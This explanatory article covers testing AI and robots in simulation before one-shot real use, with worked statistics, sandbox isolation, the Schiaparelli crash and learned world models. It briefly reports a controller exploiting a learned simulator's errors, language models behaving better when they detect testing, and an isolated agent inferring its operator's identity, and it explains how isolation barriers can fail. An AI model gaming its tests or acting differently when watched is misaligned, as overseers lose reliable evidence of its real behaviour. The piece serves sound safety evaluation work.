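# Validating AI Behaviour in Simulation When Real-World Trial and Error Is Unaffordable

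## Why some actions must be tested in simulation first

Simulation testing means running a system in an artificial copy of its surroundings to see how it behaves before anyone relies on it. Engineers have long tested aircraft, reactors and spacecraft this way, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same with robots, self-driving cars, medical devices and language models. The copy may be a set of physical equations, a duplicate of a computer network, a recording of past traffic, or a second AI model that predicts what comes next. The system chooses its actions much as it would in use, and the copy computes their consequences.

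Developers test a behaviour in simulation to validate it, which means gathering evidence that it will do what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it. For most machines, the easiest way to get this evidence is to try the real thing. A robot vacuum does no harm when it bumps into a chair, so its makers can let this happen repeatedly and correct the software as they go. They cannot do this with a one-shot behaviour, an action that must succeed on its first real use because there is no second attempt or because nobody can undo a failure.

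### When real trials cost too much

Real-world trial and error can be unworkable for three reasons. The simplest is that there is only one attempt. If a spacecraft crashes while landing on Mars, its engineers can apply what they learn only to a later mission.

Irreversible harm is a separate problem because it can also result from actions that are repeated often. An automated insulin pump doses its wearer many times a day, but a single large overdose can kill. An AI agent with access to a database can delete records that have no copy. Unlike the spacecraft's engineers, developers in these cases can sometimes lower the stakes of a real trial by using a smaller dose or backing up the data. The action is then no longer one-shot during that trial.

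The remaining reason is statistical. A single trip in a self-driving car carries little risk, but serious failures are so rare that a reasonable number of trips will not reveal them. Suppose that one serious failure in a million trips is acceptable. A car that fails a hundred times as often would still have about a nine in ten chance of completing a thousand trips without a serious failure, so a clean record over a thousand trips is weak evidence that a car is acceptable.

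A short calculation shows how many clean trials would settle the matter. Let the system fail with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and let the trials be independent of each other. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean trials can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

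(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore bound the rate at 1%, while a bound of one in a million requires 3 million. Running those continuously at one trial a minute would take nearly six years.

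Even 3 million trials is an optimistic figure, because a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Any software change that might affect failures creates a system with a different failure probability, so the count must restart. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, since 3 million trials on dry ground put no bound on the failure rate on ice.

Very small samples are common in robot testing, according to Chen and Weng (2026), whose *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* treats 30 real trials or fewer as the extremely limited case. Thirty trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 10%. If the tester instead averages a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that assumes only the scores' range, gives a 95% margin of √(ln(2/0.05)/(2·30)), or about 0.25 either way.

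*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators that use graphics processors to run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. With 3,000 simulated robots in parallel, 3 million trials take a thousand rounds, and no physical robot breaks. However, the test actions may not stay inside the simulation, and the results may not hold in the real world.

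### Keeping test actions away from the world

An effector is anything through which a system changes the world, such as a motor, a pump, a network request or a database command. Isolation is the technical barrier that stops actions taken in a simulation or test from reaching real effectors. Some of the barriers in use are much stronger than others.

The weakest form of isolation is an instruction: the tester tells a language model that it is taking part in an exercise and must not touch real accounts. This barely isolates the model, because every effector stays connected and every action stays possible. The instruction protects the world only if the model understands and obeys it, so the safeguard assumes the intended behaviour that the test is supposed to check.

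In shadow mode, the system runs on live inputs while the surrounding software records its outputs without carrying them out. For example, a car's computer can choose steering angles while a human drives, and engineers can later compare its choices with the driver's. The barrier that keeps the outputs from taking effect is usually software, so a wrong setting can let them through. Any requests the system sends to get its inputs also still reach live services. Shadow mode is also limited as evidence because the world responds to the human's actions, not the system's. If the computer would have drifted out of its lane, the next camera image still shows the car in the lane, so testers can't see whether the computer would have recovered. Replays of recorded situations have the same limitation. *Sim2Val* (2025) distinguishes simple replay, in which the recording continues regardless of what the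 tested system decides, from more elaborate versions in which simulated road users react and the software regenerates the sensor data.

Developers can close this loop by rerouting the system's outputs to a model. Motor commands go to equations that describe the motor, database commands go to a copy of the database, and the system receives the simulated result as its next input. The danger is that developers may forget to reroute something. For example, an address in a configuration file may still point to a production system, which real users depend on. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) lists unsafe network connections among the risks that arise once testers attach production software to a simulated environment. If they also attach real devices, failures can then reach the physical world, so the test rig needs interlocks and emergency stops.

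With restricted credentials, the tested system holds a password or key that real services accept for a few harmless operations, or for none, so any service that receives a misdirected command refuses it. Security engineers call the underlying principle least privilege, which means that each program receives only the permissions its task requires. The system can still do anything the account allows, including reading private data or overloading a service with permitted requests. It may also find a stronger key that somebody left in a file, or a flaw in the service that checks the keys.

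The strongest arrangement is to have no connection at all, so that the motor has no power or the computer has no route to any outside network. Disconnecting the network is not enough to isolate software, because a program can also attack the machine that hosts it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore sorts isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the host system it must not escape from or compromise, and the network through which it might reach others. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page for its evaluation software Inspect, describes how a tested model's shell commands and code run in a separate, isolated environment, while the main evaluation process handles the request itself.

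An AI system cut off from outside networks can still learn from what is in its environment, and people can carry its outputs out. In one trial, AISI blocked an agent's external network access, apart from internal relays to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its situation. The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network configuration and security certificates. It also inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research. None of this changed anything outside the test, but it matters for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is being tested. An agent that knows who runs its environment can guess what the environment is for.

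Developers usually combine several of these barriers, which is sensible because test actions have reached real systems more than once. But the more isolated a test is, the more its evidence depends on how accurately the simulation copies the real world. A car in a sealed simulator meets only the traffic that somebody programmed or recorded, rather than the real traffic it would meet in shadow mode.

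### Where simulation and reality part

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in reality when a system behaves the same way in both. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the differences between the two environments from the difference in how well a system performs in them. For validation, the difference in performance matters. A simulator may model a floor's friction incorrectly without affecting whether a cautious robot falls. It may also get nearly everything right except the one quantity a landing depends on.

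Wrong physics is the most familiar source of error in simulation. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, but real limbs bend and vibrate under load. They model contact as a few points or springs, although real materials deform and friction varies with speed. They rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so the real motor delivers less torque than the simulated one when the load is greatest. Even correct equations need accurate values for mass and friction, some of which change as parts wear. The computer also solves the equations in small time steps, and the errors from these steps can accumulate over a long task.

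Simulated sensors and motors also differ from real ones. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to every measurement, but the noise of a real depth camera depends on distance, surface and temperature, and one bad reading makes the next more likely to be bad. Simulated motors tend to respond at once, whereas real ones lag, and the manufacturer's control software may filter or cap a command without the developer's knowledge.

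A simulator can also lack the situation that matters. Debris on the ground, a hot motor or a lost data packet will not occur unless somebody has put it in. This problem is worse when the simulator is itself an AI system. Developers increasingly test robots and driving software in world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict the result of an action, often as video. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that the recordings cover only the actions the original driver took. Human drivers seldom steer towards a wall, so the model has little data on what happens when a car does, but testing a faulty driving system requires exactly such predictions. Realistic video does not make a model reliable. Of the two driving world models the researchers compared, the one with the better video quality followed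 commanded actions less well. They would count a world model's results as safety evidence only within a declared range of conditions, and only after measurements have shown that success in the model correlates with success in reality within that range.

Other people and agents also behave differently in reality than in simulation. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually represent humans as simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions. Real people hesitate, misunderstand and change their habits. Pedestrians who find that a robot always gives way may start to walk in front of it, and recordings made before the robot arrived cannot include that reaction.

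The last source of difference between simulated and real behaviour is the tested system itself. A system trained in a simulator learns whatever scores well there, which can include exploiting the simulator's errors. For example, a simulated robot may move fastest by pressing its foot slightly into a badly modelled floor. Even in a perfectly accurate simulation, a language model can behave better than it would in real use if it detects that it is being tested.

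Developers narrow the gap between simulation and reality in three main ways. To calibrate the simulator, engineers record how the real machine moves, choose the masses, friction values and delays that reproduce the recording, and sometimes train a neural network to predict the remaining error. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's parameters at random during training, so that the learned behaviour does not depend on one exact setting being right. This works to the extent that reality falls within or near the range of variation. Closed-loop control works during real use, repeatedly measuring the results of the machine's actions and correcting them. A robot that measures its balance hundreds of times a second can compensate for a small error in its assumed weight before it falls. But feedback takes time, and it cannot correct an action whose first result is irreversible.

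### What a clean simulated record guarantees

Three million simulated runs without a failure bound the simulated failure rate at one in a million. A mathematical result limits how far the real-world failure rate can differ from the simulated one. It holds for every kind of simulator, provided that the tested system follows the same rule for choosing actions in both settings. The limit uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

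"The run ends in failure" is one such event. It follows at once from the definition that

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + total variation distance between simulated and real runs.

Nobody can measure the distance between whole runs directly, so it helps to break runs into steps. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all situations and actions, between the real next state and the simulated one. For runs of T steps that start under the same conditions,

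total variation distance between runs ≤ T × ε.

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002 in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. In their version, if every transition probability and payoff in a model is within a small margin of its true value, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) collects nearly the same reward over T steps in the model as in the real environment. The margin has to shrink with the square of both the number of steps and the number of states. Their proof sets aside runs that include a very improbable transition and, for the rest, bounds how far a small relative error can compound over T steps. Later work restated the lemma in terms of total variation, which removes the number of states from the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls that form standard.

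The clearest proof tracks the overlap between the real and simulated state distributions, as Lobel and Parr (2024) do in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The overlap is the sum, over all possible states, of the smaller of each state's real and simulated probabilities, and it equals 1 minus the total variation distance. Before the first step it is 1. At least a fraction 1 − ε of it survives each step, because from any state the two worlds share, they disagree about at most ε of the probability of what comes next. After T steps the overlap is therefore at least (1 − ε)^T, which is never less than 1 − Tε, so the distance is at most Tε. Treating failure as a state that a run never leaves ensures that the final state shows any failure along the way. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) derives the same growth, steps times per-step error,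 by induction.

For example, if a simulator has a per-step error of 0.00001, far lower than most simulators could achieve, and a run has 1,000 steps, the error over the run is up to 0.01. The real failure rate is then guaranteed only to be at most 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the 0.000001 obtained in simulation. More simulated runs would barely lower this bound, because even an infinite number would remove only the first term.

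To bring the second term down to one in a million for a run of 1,000 steps, the per-step error would have to be one in a billion. Even if engineers could recognise every real step at which the world departed from the simulator, by the rule of three they would need 3 billion real steps without a departure to establish an error that small. That is 3 million runs, as many as they would need with no simulator. Some of this data could come from safe, ordinary operation, but the error has to be small in every situation, including those close to failure, which seldom arise in ordinary operation.

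Total variation distance can also be large when the difference between simulation and reality is harmless. If a simulator always places a robot's foot slightly away from where it really lands, the two outcomes never coincide and the distance is 1, its maximum. Engineers who want a useful bound have to describe the state coarsely and then defend what they left out. An equally important premise is that the tested system behaves the same way in simulation as in reality. If it recognises the simulation and acts differently, an accurate model of the world does not help, and the model's per-step error does not measure the change.

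### A worst case, not a forecast

Given the assumptions, the real failure rate could be at most 1%, but the argument doesn't show that it is likely to be that high. Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the limit, which requires special circumstances. The example has two states, one good and one bad. In one world the system always stays in the good state. In the other, at each step it slips into the bad state with probability ε, and it never returns. Every discrepancy between the two worlds is therefore a permanent failure. Most errors in a real simulator move a limb by a millimetre or delay a signal slightly, and feedback then corrects them. Some errors even make the simulation harsher than the world.

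The per-step error is also a maximum over all situations, while a run may spend nearly all its time where the simulator is accurate. Some versions of the lemma account for this, such as the one in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), which averages the error over the situations that the policy visits in the model.

Measured errors can be much smaller than the bound. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) tested a simulator of stock levels, orders and sales both by resetting it to the real figures every week and by letting it run without resets. Stock and sales stayed well calibrated in both tests. Only the simulated deliveries matched the real weekly figures less closely in the run without resets, as random variation built up. This was one commercial simulator with no catastrophic states, so the result illustrates that errors need not compound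 but doesn't justify assuming that they won't.

There is reason to expect trouble when a behaviour is tested in the simulator it was trained in, because training searches for high scores and may find them in the simulator's errors. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the error bound for a fixed policy.

It is more practical to measure the gap between simulated and real outcomes and correct for it. A paired test runs the same case once in simulation and once in reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a small number of paired tests to estimate the average error in simulated results, then applies the correction to a much larger number of simulated runs. Chen and Weng observe that the method works best when simulation and reality differ by nearly the same amount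 every time. They add that paired tests can be hard or impossible to run, for example when nobody can reproduce a real situation in the simulator.

Their method needs no pairs. Before each real trial, an algorithm uses several simulators to bet on the outcome, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Only the real outcomes count as evidence, so a bad simulator widens the interval but never makes it invalid. In their experiments, the intervals were about half as wide as those of other methods, and about a third narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

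These savings are large for telling whether a robot succeeds in 70% or 90% of its attempts, but they make little difference for very rare failures. If simulation and reality agree in all of a hundred paired tests, then by the rule of three they could still disagree in up to 3% of cases, and that 3% could include every one-in-a-million failure.

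## A walking robot that tests a step in a model of its body

A robot can itself use a simulation to check an action before carrying it out. Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse of Bielefeld University in Germany designed reaCog, a small controller for six-legged walking, and described it in *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* (2017). The controller normally moves the legs directly. When the next step would make the robot fall, it stops the legs, tries other movements in an internal model of the body, and carries out one that keeps the model upright.

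ReaCog extends an older controller called Walknet, an artificial neural network based on experiments with stick insects. The walker has six legs with three joints each, which gives it 18 joint angles. The body's position and orientation account for only six of these degrees of freedom, leaving the controller 12 free choices at every moment. Walknet gives each leg its own controller instead of using a central calculation. Each leg controller has two main modules, swing, which lifts the leg and moves it forward, and stance, which keeps the foot on the ground and pushes the body along. Each module has a "motivation unit" that turns it on or off, and the two units inhibit each other so that only one module runs at a time. Stance starts when the foot touches the ground, and swing starts when the leg reaches the rear end of its range.

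Neighbouring legs also exchange a few signals. For example, a swinging hind leg delays the lift of the leg in front of it. Regular stepping patterns emerge from these local rules without anyone programming a gait into the network. *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* (Schilling, Hoinville and colleagues, 2013) reviews tests of the network in simulation and on several six-legged robots.

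### The step that would topple the robot

Suppose the left hind leg has reached its rear limit and must swing forward. The left middle leg and the right hind leg should hold up the rear of the body meanwhile. If both are too far forward, lifting the left hind leg tips the robot over backwards, because the robot can't grip the ground with its feet as a stick insect can. It could avoid falling by stepping backwards with the left middle leg before lifting the hind leg, but Walknet uses backward steps only when the whole robot walks backwards.

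ReaCog finds this movement by trial and error in the body model. A stability sensor serves as the problem detector and fires as soon as the swing module of the left hind leg becomes active, before the foot leaves the ground. The signal flips a switch between the leg controllers and the body. Motor commands now go to the body model, and the leg controllers receive the model's computed joint angles in place of the real sensor readings. Until the switch flips back, no command from the leg controllers reaches the motors, and the robot stands still.

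The detector's signal also starts a search for another movement, since simulating the same dangerous step again would be pointless. The signal excites units that represent movements of the nearby legs, and this excitation spreads outwards with some random noise, so the search is likely to begin near the problem. The excited units feed a winner-take-all layer, where each unit inhibits the others until only one remains active. Modules already running suppress their counterparts in this layer, so the winner is always a movement from outside the current context. Another layer records the movements already tried and prevents repeats.

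The body model then performs the selected movement and continues walking for four simulated seconds, or about three to four step cycles. If the model's stability detector detects instability, the controller resets the model to the robot's actual posture, which is easy because the real legs have not moved, and tests another movement. Otherwise, the switch flips back and the legs perform the movement. The controller still treats this first real execution as a test and starts a new search if the robot becomes unstable.

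In Schilling and Cruse's example, the search first picked a stance movement of the left hind leg. This changed nothing, and the model became unstable again when it resumed walking. The search then picked the backward step with the left middle leg. In the model, that leg took over the weight, so the hind leg could lift safely. The robot then made the same step and walked on. Its movement differed slightly from the prediction because the right middle leg was so near its rear limit that a slight passive movement could start a swing. But the leg controllers kept reacting to their sensors, and the robot soon settled into a regular gait.

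### A simulated body inside a simulated world

The "real" robot in these tests was also simulated, using a dynamic simulation that computes forces. The internal body model covers only the geometry of the limbs. The tests therefore show that a simple model can predict a more detailed simulation well enough to choose a step, but they do not measure a sim-to-real gap. Schilling and Cruse planned to transfer the controller to a physical robot next.

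The researchers also had to create the dangerous posture artificially, because Walknet does not normally get into it. In 100 runs, they made one randomly chosen leg land about 5 centimetres (a third of a full step) too far forward. The walker never became unstable, so the ordinary leg controllers were sufficient. In another 100 runs, they displaced two legs. Eight of these runs became unstable, each time after a disturbance to a middle leg and the diagonally opposite hind leg. The search found a solution in all eight, and in two of them slowing down was enough. Eight successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a search that failed 31% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

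The method also requires a robot that can wait safely during the search, as a walker with six feet on the ground can and a spacecraft falling towards a planet cannot. For some robots, real trials are practical. Schilling and Cruse compare their controller with that of Antoine Cully and colleagues, whose six-legged robot responds to the loss of a leg by trying new movements on its real body, guided by a map of behaviours computed in advance.

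Rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, provides a biological parallel to the motor-output switch. The brain's motor areas are active, but circuits in the brainstem inhibit the motor neurons, and most skeletal muscles go limp. The eye muscles and the diaphragm keep working, and small twitches still occur. In REM sleep behaviour disorder the inhibition fails, and people punch, kick or leap out of bed, often in ways that match the dream they describe on waking. This physiology is established, but the idea that dreaming serves as rehearsal is disputed. The Finnish psychologist Antti Revonsuo proposed in 2000 that dreaming evolved as practice in dealing with threats, while critics point out that many dreams contain no threat. The limp muscles don't show who is right, since they protect a sleeper from injury whatever dreams are for.

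### When a search finds the model's mistakes

Schilling and Cruse built their body model by hand, and their search chooses among a small set of ready-made movements. A more powerful search can exploit the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) reported a clear case in *World Models*, using a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

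The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random. They trained one neural network to compress each image into 64 numbers and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then used the second network in place of the game to train a very small controller with 1,088 adjustable parameters. The controller was trained with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and builds on the highest-scoring ones.

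In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters in the learned simulator from shooting during some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither works in the actual game. The controller's inputs included the simulator's internal state, which gave it an unusual advantage, as if a player could read the game engine's memory.

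The learned simulator produces a probability distribution over what comes next and draws from it at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the simulator nearly always picks the most probable continuation, and at a high one it picks improbable continuations more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then ran each controller 100 times in the actual game.

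| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the simulator, but in the game it did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. Whether a monster shoots is a discrete event, which the simulator represents as a separate peak in the distribution. With so little randomness, the simulator never sampled from that peak, so no fireballs appeared whatever the controller did, and it could score well without learning to dodge.

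More randomness brought the fireballs back and made their paths harder to predict. It also made the simulator's errors harder to exploit, because a controller cannot reliably steer the simulator into a particular mistake when the next state is partly random, though it can still dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than in training. This resembles domain randomisation, except that temperature varies the outcome of each step rather than the simulator's parameters. Too much randomness makes the task too hard to learn, which is why the score in the game fell again at 1.30. But results at 1.30 also varied much less, and for a behaviour that gets only one attempt, a lower average with fewer very bad runs may be better.

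Ha and Schmidhuber could not have chosen the best temperature from simulator scores, because the setting with the highest simulated score produced the worst controller in the actual game. They identified 1.15 as the best only by playing that game hundreds of times. Nobody can tune a simulator this way if the first real attempt must succeed.

### Judging robots in generated video

Robot developers now also use learned simulators, usually world models that generate video, to test policies trained elsewhere. Each test starts from a camera image and runs without a physical robot or a hand-built virtual copy of the room.

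Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that video models can rank policies well. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, ran eight policies from a public leaderboard of real-world robot tests through a video model, starting from the first images of the real trials. A language model that can interpret video scored the 4,186 resulting clips. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The evaluation took a total of 100 hours of processing time on high-end graphics processors. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies.

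Success rates are harder to predict than rankings. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind compared its video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. By contrast, the learned simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tended to make tasks easier than in reality, and the one in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave slightly higher scores than real tests did.

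A near-perfect correlation can coexist with a simulator that hides most failures. Let a policy succeed in a fraction s of real attempts, and suppose the simulator reproduces every success but shows a fraction h of the failures as successes. Then

simulated success rate = s + h(1 − s) = h + (1 − h)s.

For any fixed h below 1, this is a rising straight line in s, so the correlation across policies is exactly 1. If h is 0.8, a policy that fails in 10% of real attempts fails in only 2% of simulated ones, but the policies are still ranked correctly. The ranking is enough to choose the best of eight policies, but not to determine whether that policy is safe to use.

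This pattern appears in *DreamTrue* (2026), which compared video models with a conventional simulator that supplied the true outcomes. For the baseline model, the best-fitting line put the predicted success rate at 0.919 times the true rate plus 0.087, close to what the formula gives when h is between 0.08 and 0.09. The model most visibly overestimated success for policies that rarely succeeded, because it generated completed grasps where the robot had missed the object.

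In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this tendency optimism bias and attribute it to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They altered successful command sequences to include errors that should cause failure, such as a weak grip or an early release, and tested whether 12 video model configurations showed the failure. Scores for showing failures ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 out of 100. Further training on one robot's data raised a model's task completion score under normal commands from 14 to 92, but lowered its score for showing failures from 48.7 to 23.1. Using a larger model did not reliably help either.

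An altered command does not always cause a failure, though. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of alteration and ran the altered sequences before labelling them. In one set of simulated tasks, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences in the test data still succeeded. The alterations may have been more severe in one study than in the other, but we can be sure a predicted success is an error only if someone has checked the outcome.

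Even when compared with verified outcomes, the released model that Xu and colleagues tested on these tasks rated 79% of the failures as successes, and its scores separated successes from failures no better than chance. On another set of tasks it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated nearly all the successes as failures, so a low rate of false optimism proves little by itself.

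The researchers then trained the model further on altered sequences with verified outcomes, both failures and successes. On the first set of tasks, the share of failures rated as successes fell to 30%, and a randomly chosen success now scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 74% of the time. But the model also rejected 38% of the real successes, compared with 31% for a version trained further without the altered sequences. In tests on a physical robot arm with a different model, 27 of 30 failures looked like successes after training on successful demonstrations alone. Adding the verified sequences reduced this to 10.

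A video model's optimism matters less when developers use it to look for dangerous behaviour, because they can check whatever they find. The Google DeepMind team edited hazards into camera images and ran a policy on them. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. Safe behaviour in a generated scene gives much less information, because the episodes lasted only eight seconds and the model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

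## A failed Mars landing and an AI-planned Mars drive

A spacecraft falling towards Mars cannot pause to test its next move as the six-legged walker does, and nobody on Earth can take over the controls. Radio signals take about 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way, depending on the positions of the planets (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*), so a spacecraft waits at least eight minutes for a reply. The European test lander Schiaparelli needed only about six minutes for its whole descent. It had one attempt, and its software had to make every decision.

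A rover on the ground can at least stop and wait. NASA's rover Perseverance has a top speed of about 152 metres an hour (Brown, 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*), so it could cover roughly 20 to 120 metres in the 8 to 48 minutes between sending a picture and receiving an answer. Its drivers therefore send instructions in batches and see the results later. If the rover gets stuck, no other vehicle can pull it out. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes recovery from such a failure as impossible.

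Engineers relied on simulation for Schiaparelli's landing in 2016 and for two Perseverance drives in December 2025. Schiaparelli was an automatic system that followed rules its engineers had written, while a language model planned the routes for the two drives.

### A lander that calculated it was underground

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing before a larger mission planned for 2020. The lander entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016 and crashed about five minutes later. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report of the inquiry board chaired by ESA's Inspector General, traces the crash to a few seconds after the parachute opened.

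Schiaparelli tracked its attitude, or orientation in space, by adding up its rotations. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measured how fast the lander was turning. The software multiplied each rate by the elapsed time and added the result to the previous attitude. An error in this sum remains until another measurement corrects it.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. For a moment it turned faster than the IMU could measure, so the IMU set a flag to signal that it was saturated. While the flag was set, the software added up rotation at the maximum measurable rate, as if the lander were spinning steadily in one direction, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, and the software calculated that the lander was nearly upside down.

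The flag's duration mattered most. The designers thought it lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it. If the limiting rate were, for illustration, 180 degrees per second, the software would have added less than 3 degrees in 15 milliseconds. It would have needed about 0.9 seconds to add 165 degrees.

The swinging soon died down, and Schiaparelli descended normally under its parachute, tilting by less than 3 degrees. The wrong attitude did no harm until the radar came on, 56 seconds after the parachute deployment began. The radar correctly measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this into an altitude:

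altitude = measured distance × cos(angle between the axis and the vertical).

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a correct measurement of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of −3.9 kilometres, which is below the ground.

The software compared the radar's data with the IMU's, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had assumed that any mismatch meant trouble with the radar rather than the attitude estimate. Since the lander could not land without radar, they had also programmed it to use the radar data anyway once the time ran out. The lander then entered its final descent mode, which releases the parachute and back shell when the altitude falls below a calculated limit. This was planned for between 1.2 and 0.6 kilometres up, according to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*. Because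 the estimated altitude was negative, it was already below the limit, and Schiaparelli dropped its parachute within seconds, while still about 3.7 kilometres above the surface.

Schiaparelli's thrusters should then have fired for about 30 seconds. The software was meant to switch them off when the lander's energy, calculated from its altitude and speed, fell below a threshold. The large negative altitude made the calculated energy negative too, so the thrusters stopped after three seconds, the shortest burn the software allowed. The lander fell for another 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres an hour. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* describes how the lander had already switched on its systems for use on the ground.

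The lander was under closed-loop control throughout, but the error was in the measured state itself, so every later correction made things worse.

### What the simulations left out

Before the flight, the team could check the whole landing only in a simulator, which combined models of the atmosphere, the lander, the parachute, the sensors and the control software. The engineers used it for Monte Carlo analysis, simulating many landings with uncertain quantities drawn at random for each, and set safety margins from the spread of results. NASA uses the same approach, and the inquiry board considered it state of the art. Like domain randomisation, it only varies the parameters of a model, so it cannot produce an effect that the model leaves out.

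The simulator's parachute model left out two effects during inflation. A parachute that opens at supersonic speed moves sideways, and its area grows and shrinks as the air behind the lander churns. NASA had found that the irregular forces from these effects grow steeply above Mach 1.4 and become severe at Mach 2. Schiaparelli's parachute opened at an estimated Mach 2.05, and the board concluded that the changes in parachute area could explain the fast rotation on their own. The simulator also assumed that the parachute's position as it began to fill depended on the lander's attitude at the moment of firing, which NASA's experience contradicts.

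A better simulation could have predicted this. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) simulated the deployment with a more detailed model, and a significant number of runs exceeded the IMU's limit. ESA's simulations had also contained a warning. One Monte Carlo case had produced a rotation rate of more than 150 degrees per second around a single axis, but the team did not investigate what would happen in slightly worse conditions.

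The hardware tests had gaps as well. Engineers connected test versions of the lander's sensors and computers to a simulated environment, but they could not make the IMU respond to simulated motion. They therefore tested the control software with a mathematical model of the IMU, which the main contractor had written instead of the supplier. The team had also cancelled a parachute drop from high altitude. That test would have taken place below the speed of sound, unlike the parachute's deployment on Mars, and the board concluded that it would not have revealed the problem.

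By contrast, the simulation of the control software seems to have been accurate. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that the simulation reproduced the premature end of the landing when investigators gave it the erroneous data. The software also did what its specification required, but the specification that engineers had checked it against did not properly cover saturation. Another incomplete requirement led to a sign error in the software, although later tests showed that this had no influence on the crash.

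### The missing checks

The board believed that Schiaparelli could potentially have landed even after the attitude estimate went wrong, since the other sensors were working. It recommended checks that need no parachute model at all:

- The altitude cannot be negative.
- The altitude cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second.
- During the final descent, the lander cannot accelerate downwards faster than gravity would pull it.
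- The measured altitude and acceleration should roughly match the timeline calculated before the flight.

The board also wanted a check on the lander's estimated attitude. The radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down. After detecting the error, the software would also have needed another way to continue, so the board suggested using the radar to work out the lander's tilt and adding backup modes that could attempt a landing with degraded data.

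These omissions happened partly because nobody expected the IMU to saturate. The project was also short of money throughout, and it dropped its backup electronics midway through development. Launch opportunities for Mars come only every 26 months, and the board found that pressure to meet the 2016 one encouraged shortcuts in handling faults.

For future landings, the board recommended adding worst-case analysis to the Monte Carlo runs. In this analysis, engineers choose an unfavourable combination of conditions and examine how the system responds, without first estimating how likely the combination is. One of the models it recommended is deliberately crude and shakes the simulated lander with a force that keeps changing in size and direction, so that engineers can test the control software without predicting exactly how a parachute inflates.

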